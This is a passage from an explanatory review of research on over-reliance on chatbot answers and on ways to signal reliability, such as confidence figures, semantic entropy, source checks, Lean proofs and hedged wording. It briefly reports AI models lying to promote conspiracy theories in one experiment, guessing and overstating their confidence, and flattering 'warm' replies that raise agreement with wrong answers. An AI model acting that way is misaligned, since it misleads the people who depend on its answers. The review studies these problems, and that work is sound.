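The later experiments in the series of five also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of Study 3, in which the screen repeated the payment rule with every question.

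| Group in Study 3 | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Across the experiments that measured accuracy and offered no payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

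People were more confident with the AI, even though they were less accurate. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, the average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In Study 3 they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without the AI, and this cost them money. Based on the shares in the table, a typical person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

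Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to make people decline when the AI was available, but none of the three experiments with payment supported this. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. Although an interface usually cannot pay users to be accurate, it can make them pause.

### What always-wrong advice can show

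When an AI is usually right, following it is often sensible, so it is hard to tell good judgement from blind acceptance. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by making the advice wrong. They showed that people accept false answers with confidence and give up correct answers of their own.

They also argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was unreliable. This goes too far, since the participants couldn't have known that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has good reason to follow it on these six. The researchers found that three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered five of the six correctly. Under the strategy-based definition of appropriate reliance, people may therefore have been reasonable to accept some of the wrong answers.

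The design also can't show how well people tell good advice from bad, because participants saw almost no good advice. For the same reason, the fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't estimate how chatbots affect people's accuracy in daily life. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether advice from an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

The cause of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. But they did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. People may instead trust AI, or find it easier to copy an answer than to think of one.

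### The same words can have different effects

Confident wording affects people strongly even when they can't see the answer. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 450 people. A 2024 version by Zhou and colleagues describes three of the experiments, each with 50 people. Participants in a quiz game saw a question and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, for no points.

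In one experiment, people relied on the AI 95% of the time when it sounded certain and 10% of the time when it sounded doubtful. Moderately confident phrases were harder to interpret, and people relied on them about five percentage points more often when the system usually sounded doubtful than when it usually sounded certain. People seem to judge a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" against how confident the system usually sounds.

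People also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for mathematics and abstract algebra (58–60% of the time) than for philosophy, religion and law (50–53%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may still think of AI as a machine that is good at calculating. Even if a developer matched a chatbot's phrases to its accuracy, people could therefore still rely on the same phrase too much in one subject and too little in another.

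People may rely much more on an AI that they consider competent, but a polite greeting alone seems to do little to make them see it that way. In the 2024 version of this work, greetings raised reliance by only 1.68% on average. Reliance differed by 30% between people whose views of the AI's competence differed, but this is a correlation and doesn't show that greetings caused the difference. The 2025 abstract reports the better-known result, that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more.

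The game hides the answers to isolate the effect of wording. This limits what it can show, because the players saw only the question and the phrase, while a real user can also notice that an answer looks wrong.

### Friendly and conversational chatbots

A whole reply in a conversational style may have more effect than a single greeting. In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false information from an AI health assistant that was either more or less conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the more conversational assistant more credible, apparently because it made them less likely to think of machines as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgements.

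The experiment also tested a tool for checking the answer. One group had no tool, another saw a small warning icon, a third had to click a button to check the answer before going on, and a fourth could click it if they wished. Checking the answer made people more sceptical, but the icon alone did not. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it.

Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information, which is closer to trust than to reliance. All of the information was false, so the experiment can't show whether people who use the tool would still trust true answers. The people who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, but this objection doesn't apply to the group that had to click.

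Longer conversations with an AI do not reliably lead people to the truth either. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and people rated the one that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. Still, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

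### Familiarity with the subject and the decision to check

Real users can often look an answer up, and many believe they notice when an AI is wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of those who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across a false but plausible answer, and more than half of that group said they had recognised it by its poor quality. But people can only report the errors they noticed, and one respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

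In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 (2025). The chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

People who felt familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as were people who trusted chatbots more. Participants rated their familiarity only after answering, so some of it may have come from reading the chatbot's reply. Knowledge of how chatbots work was more useful. People who had more of it were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and there was no clear difference when it was right.

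Half the participants chatted with a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of people with the neutral version. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large for right answers, though it narrowly missed statistical significance there. Warmth may therefore make people agree more with any answer.

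Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were less likely to open one if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. They were almost equally likely to check right and wrong answers. They may have checked more often than they would at home, because they had a search button beside the chatbot and knew that the extension was recording their browsing.

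## Where can a reliability signal come from?

People can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, so an interface needs other evidence of reliability. This evidence can come from the model that wrote the answer, through its internal probabilities, its replies when questioned, or a comparison of several of its answers. It can also come from documents, formal checkers and users.

### The model's own probabilities

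An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60, so long answers score low just because they are long, and researchers often average over the tokens instead. This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often don't release these numbers for their commercial models.

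Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. Suppose a model gives "four hours" a probability of 0.40, "4 hours" 0.35 and "at least four hours" 0.15. Each phrase looks doubtful on its own, although the model gives their shared meaning a total probability of 0.90.

A wrong answer can have a very high probability. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often answer multiple-choice questions in two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. The probabilities from larger models separate right answers from wrong ones better. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities of the answer letters gave an AUROC of about 0.75.

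The signal is weaker in long texts. *Lost in Stories* (2026) calculated entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. In stories by two models, passages that contradicted the rest of the plot averaged 1.28 bits, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 for the whole text. A gap that small could help a program choose which passages to check first, but it couldn't justify marking a sentence as false.

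### Asking the model

In the method called P(True), which Steyvers and colleagues applied to trivia questions, the model judges whether its own answer is true. This takes one more short request and still requires access to the probabilities. It can miss an error that comes from a false claim in the training text, because the same model is likely to judge that claim true when it checks the answer.

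The simplest method is to ask for a confidence figure along with the answer. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words. To grade such figures, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer at 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower is better. If the real chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score is

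p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The score also rewards discrimination. The invented system A, which showed "70%" on every answer, would score 0.21. System B, which sorted its answers into "90%" and "10%", would score 0.09.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some were nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The worst score, 0.367, belonged to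 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test.

The paper concludes that accuracy and calibration are separate abilities, because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends partly on accuracy, because a model that is always right and always states 100% confidence gets a perfect 0. The models that scored worse than random guessing despite reasonable accuracy are stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate.

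*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Developers therefore can't correct a model's stated confidence by subtracting a fixed amount.

A model's stated confidence can be far too high on open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, while putting 50% on every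 problem would have scored 0.25.

The figures were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the 17, but should expect most attempts to fail. These results rest on only nine successes, and some of the problems were closely related. The selection may also have exaggerated the overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many overestimates.

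### Why models guess, and how often

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

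Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Developers who want good test results therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to be scored differently, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

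Developers can also change what they reward in training. If they subtract the Brier score from the reward, a wrong answer lowers the reward by 0.81 when the model states 90% confidence, but by only 0.01 when it states 10%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several recent papers on calibration rewards, including one on stating confidence in long answers. Such rewards need questions with known answers, so a model could become well calibrated on exam questions and stay overconfident on the questions people ask in practice.

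Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as follows:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. It is easy to misread. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described it as the share of all answers that are wrong. The same article gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to 142% if both were shares of all answers. The model actually answered about 40 of every 100 questions wrongly, which is 88% of the 46 it did not get right.

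The rates for current models vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, had rates of 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it then removed questions that had become too easy, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

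A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among the ones it answered. A tiny model that got 5 of 100 questions right and had a hallucination rate of 8% would give about eight wrong answers, so roughly three in five of its answers would be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it failed to get right, but only about 13% of the ones it answered. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which the hallucination rate doesn't provide.

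The test also measures only recall. Models take it without search tools or documents (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), so the rates don't apply to a chatbot that looks things up.

### Asking the same question several times

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement like this is a warning, because a model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it.

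Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. Kuhn and colleagues developed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues brought it to wide attention in the journal *Nature* in 2024. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical version. A program collects five answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each one implies the other. For example, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) counts "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" as one answer. The program then calculates the entropy over the groups:

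H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Grouping by meaning ensures that "four hours" and "4 hours" count as the same answer.

Suppose three models answer an invented question about how long to wait between taking two drugs. The right answer is four hours.

| Model | Five sampled answers, in hours | Shares of the groups | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
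| X | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 bits | Right |
| Y | 2, 4, 1, 2, 6 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 bits | Wrong |
| Z | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 bits | Wrong |

For model Y, the group of two answers contributes 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.53 bits and each of the three single answers contributes 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, for a total of 1.92. This high value is a correct warning to the reader. But model Z gets the same perfect score as model X even though its answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates this failure with five identical wrong answers. More samples would hardly help, because if model Z gives "two hours" 99% of the time, 15 samples still have an 86% chance of all agreeing.

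*Do small language models know what they don't know?* reports a real case with the same pattern as model Y. A small model chose option D with a token entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The entropy and the samples can't come from the same settings, because a model that put almost all the probability on D would nearly always answer D. The signal therefore depends on how much randomness the developer chooses.

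In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors like model Z's. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested how well several methods separated right answers from each kind of error, using four models from 2024 and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | The same error every time |
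|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise errors from the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer. The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Probes require access to the model's internals and many answers that someone has already graded.

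Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column, because Tan and colleagues chose errors where the model's samples agreed. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative. Within two families of models, the number of errors that varied between samples fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this pattern continues in newer models, checking whether samples agree will miss a growing share of their mistakes.

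A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Among the questions on which one model repeated an error, a larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Models may be more likely to share errors that come from popular beliefs. *The Confidence Manifold* found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

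Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. If someone asks for a good name for a cat, five different suggestions may all be fine, but the entropy will be as high as it can be. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes this objection to treating variety as a sign of error. Semantic entropy suits questions with one short answer. For longer replies, a program has to separate the claims and test each one.

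Generating five samples takes about five times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them takes up to 20 more comparisons. Each sample should come from a fresh conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that answers already in a conversation make a model's new answers more alike, and that wrong ones can lead it to repeat the mistake. If a user asks "are you sure?" three times in the same chat and gets the same answer, that is weaker evidence that the answer is right than if it had come from separate chats.

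### Checking claims against documents

A program can compare an answer with documents such as a drug reference or a contract. It splits the answer into claims, searches for relevant passages, and uses a model to classify each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Checking twelve claims against five passages each takes 60 comparisons, plus the searches. The method can catch a self-consistent error if the document gives the right answer.

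The check measures whether a source supports a claim, but a supported claim can still be false or wrong for the case at hand. An outdated drug reference will support an outdated dose, and a search may find guidance for adults when the patient is a child. The model that compares the claim with the passage can also get the comparison wrong. Checking each claim won't reveal that the answer omits a treatment, unless the program also looks for important points in the documents that the answer leaves out.

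Checks against documents are easiest to interpret when everyone agrees on which documents to use. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of AI on 120 legal tasks, provides source documents for each task. Artificial Analysis checks every piece of work against them and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria.

### Formal proof and the Riemann hypothesis

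A formal checker gives the strongest signal, but only for claims that someone can state in an exact language. In Lean, a language for mathematics, a program called the kernel accepts a proof of a statement only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how confident the author was.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. A day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics and is expert-reviewed.

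The certification used four criteria from the mathematics blog Xena. The statement must be the one mathematicians mean, the code must compile, the code must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Computers can test the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because a fault in one could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

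People have to judge whether the statement is right. In words, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that explains the statement part by part, counts 19 lines for this and four related theorems in the release. Those lines rely on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib, which also have to be right. Still, a reader who trusts the library and the checkers can examine about twenty lines instead of 17 million.

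Even this short statement contained a mistake at first. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), David Loeffler and Michael Stoll report that their original version did not exclude the case s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so their construction produced an arbitrary one. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. It turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm, but nobody could have known this from the statement alone.

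Accidentally writing a false statement is safer than writing one that is too easy, because a false statement has no valid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. It looks right and compiles, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³ contradicts it. When a statement is too easy, a checker will accept its proof. This happened in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, where two of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's answers exploited missing conditions in the questions. One question accidentally allowed a quantity to be zero, which made its equation trivial. Both answers were correct for the questions as written, but neither solved the intended problem.

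A "checked in Lean" label can also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but an interface that showed a green tick beside those papers would mislead people. The checks are still valuable. A sign error has since led to three of the papers being retracted, and none of the three had Lean code.

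Formal checking can take a lot of computation and human work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof consists of 175,187 files and that one independent checker needed about 28 minutes to go through all of it. Xena describes running out of memory on an earlier AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Formal proofs are also usually much longer than human ones. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of their lengths the "de Bruijn factor" and says it is probably very large in theoretical computer science. AI can now do much of the writing, but people still have to read the formal statement, which can also be a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines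 of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain.

Most questions people ask chatbots can't be stated formally, though parts of an answer may be. In the antibiotic example, a program that checked the arithmetic would have caught the tenfold error in converting the dose, but not that the daily dose was too low for the child.

### Ratings and error reports from users

Users can supply evidence that no automatic check has, such as whether a repair worked. A thumbs-up button takes little effort and works for any subject. But most people press it just after reading, before they know whether the answer was right, so the button mainly measures whether they liked the answer.

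A high average rating could make a wrong answer look reliable, because people often like answers for reasons other than accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In the conspiracy experiment, people gave better ratings to the AI that argued for the false theory. These preferences also shape a model's training, so the same bias can affect both an answer and the rating meant to warn people about it.

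Longer questionnaires have a similar limit. *The System Hallucination Scale* measures how reliable a system seems to users. The results can help a designer find out what bothers people, but they don't show how many errors those people missed.

An error report is more informative than a rating because it describes the error. But the absence of a report is little evidence that an answer is right. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users report one in ten of those, the interface can mark five of them, but the other 45 will look the same as the 950 right answers.

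Community notes let users correct each other. On the social network X, a note appears under a post when contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, which makes it harder for one side to get a note shown just because they like it. This works for public posts that many people read, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the next person to ask may get different wording. To use notes, a chatbot company would have to recognise when the same false claim appears in different conversations and get permission to compare them.

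## Does it help to show how confident the AI is?

In experiments so far, people reacted to signals of the AI's confidence but only sometimes made better decisions. A signal can be a number, a word or a colour, and it can cover the whole answer or mark the parts most likely to be wrong. Some signals separate right answers from wrong ones better than readers can, which is a reason to expect that showing them would help.

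### What people think "85% confident" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, a survey and an experiment on how people respond to confidence signals. In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medication's side effects, with confidence labels or percentages under the answers.

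All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

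What people do with a confidence label depends on what they think it means. Suppose an answer about a drug contains 20 statements and is labelled "85% confident". Someone who reads this as the chance that the answer is right should check it if a mistake would be serious. Someone who reads it as the share of statements that are accurate would expect three to be false. Someone who takes it to mean that the chatbot has already checked the answer may not check it themselves.

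Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it. Warren and colleagues recommend that designers explain what the score represents. If the score is calibrated, designers could state, for example, that about 85 of every 100 answers with that score have been right.

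In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%), money (72%) or everyday questions (59%). But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

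Of the 1,000 people surveyed, about 95% said they checked answers some of the time, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. About 95% were also at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, although readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than chance.

### Labels, percentages and sources compared

In June 2025 Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

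The researchers compared six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label under the answer ("high" or "low" confidence)
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons of the sources
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

In one study, the AI's level of confidence varied independently of whether its answer was right. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, the same ratings they gave right and wrong answers, respectively. Confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the two were unrelated.

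The choice of design made little difference. Participants trusted answers with small labels or source icons more than answers with percentages, but only by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and trust ratings were often no different from those for answers with no indicator. The interviewees had mostly preferred percentages, yet participants in the experiment trusted answers with percentages least. Their lower trust may have been appropriate, since many of the answers were wrong.

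When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again, the differences between designs disappeared. On a five-point scale, average trust rose by 0.45 if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

People lost the most trust when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that this happens because the indicator led people to expect a correct answer, and that cautious indicators may therefore be better. But the extra loss was small. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 with high confidence and 0.41 with low confidence. Part of this difference may arise because high confidence had raised people's first ratings, which left more room for them to drop. An indicator that is cautious about every answer would also not help users choose which ones to check.

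Participants rated a single screenshot and didn't use it to make a decision. They couldn't open the sources, and they had little reason to study the answer closely. The experiment therefore measured first impressions and can't show whether any of the designs would reduce over-reliance or under-reliance.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

An earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), measured what people did with the answers. In September 2023, it gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced that July, four of them right and four wrong. One of these three, the control group, saw the answers without any expression of doubt. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me",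 and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

The control group, which saw the AI's answers without hedges, got 63.9% of the questions right. The group with first-person hedges got 72.8% right, a clear improvement. The group with impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which could be a chance difference. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%. Half the AI's answers were wrong, and people with the AI did much less research of their own. People without the AI reported using a web search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the control group.

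Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. They had not planned this analysis, so its figures are less certain.

| Group | Answers | Wrong AI answers accepted (over-reliance) | Right AI answers rejected (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person hedges | Without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| | With a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
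| Impersonal hedges | Without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| | With a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

The over-reliance figures include mistakes that people would have made anyway, since people without the AI gave the same wrong answers about 35% of the time.

Both kinds of hedge made people accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones. The first-person hedges may also have made people warier of the AI in general. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers than the control group even when the answer had no hedge. They were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the control group).

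Among people who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure"), 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges ("It's unclear"). More people in the impersonal group thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting information. This may be why the first-person hedges had a stronger effect.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on how often people rely on an AI. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the AI 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer might treat "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as equivalent, but users did not. Like percentages, these phrases may mean different things to the developer and the user.

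### Why a warning can make people less accurate

A warning can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how accurate the AI is and how well the warnings pick out its mistakes. For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, the change in a person's accuracy is:

Change = (1 − a) × w × G − a × r × L

Here a is the AI's accuracy, w is the share of its wrong answers that carry a warning, and r is the share of its right answers that do. A warning reduces acceptance of wrong answers by G and acceptance of right answers by L.

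In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, G was about 0.15 and L about 0.12 for impersonal hedges. For first-person hedges, G was about 0.08 and L about 0.03. The table shows what would happen if people always reacted to hedges the same way.

| AI's accuracy | Where the hedges appear | Change with impersonal hedges | Change with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | On every answer | +1.8 points | +2.7 points |
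| 90% | On every answer | −9.0 points | −1.9 points |
| 90% | On 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | +0.7 points | +0.5 points |

Hedging every answer helps slightly when half the answers are wrong, as they were in the experiment. It does harm when the AI is right nine times out of ten, because there are many more right answers for people to reject. At that accuracy, hedges help if they appear mostly on wrong answers, but the gain is small because there are few mistakes to catch. These figures are rough, and people might react more strongly to hedges they had learned to trust.

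When a mistake could do serious harm, a warning may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. A false warning also does less harm if people respond by looking the answer up instead of rejecting it. In the impersonal group, people spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes on the others.

Warnings inside an answer involve the same trade-off. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

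### Showing doubt about steps and words

A confidence signal for the whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested bolding the doubtful parts so that readers would know what to check. Researchers have tested several such designs.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared signals at three levels of detail. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one of these displays:

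- **Whole answer:** a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was.
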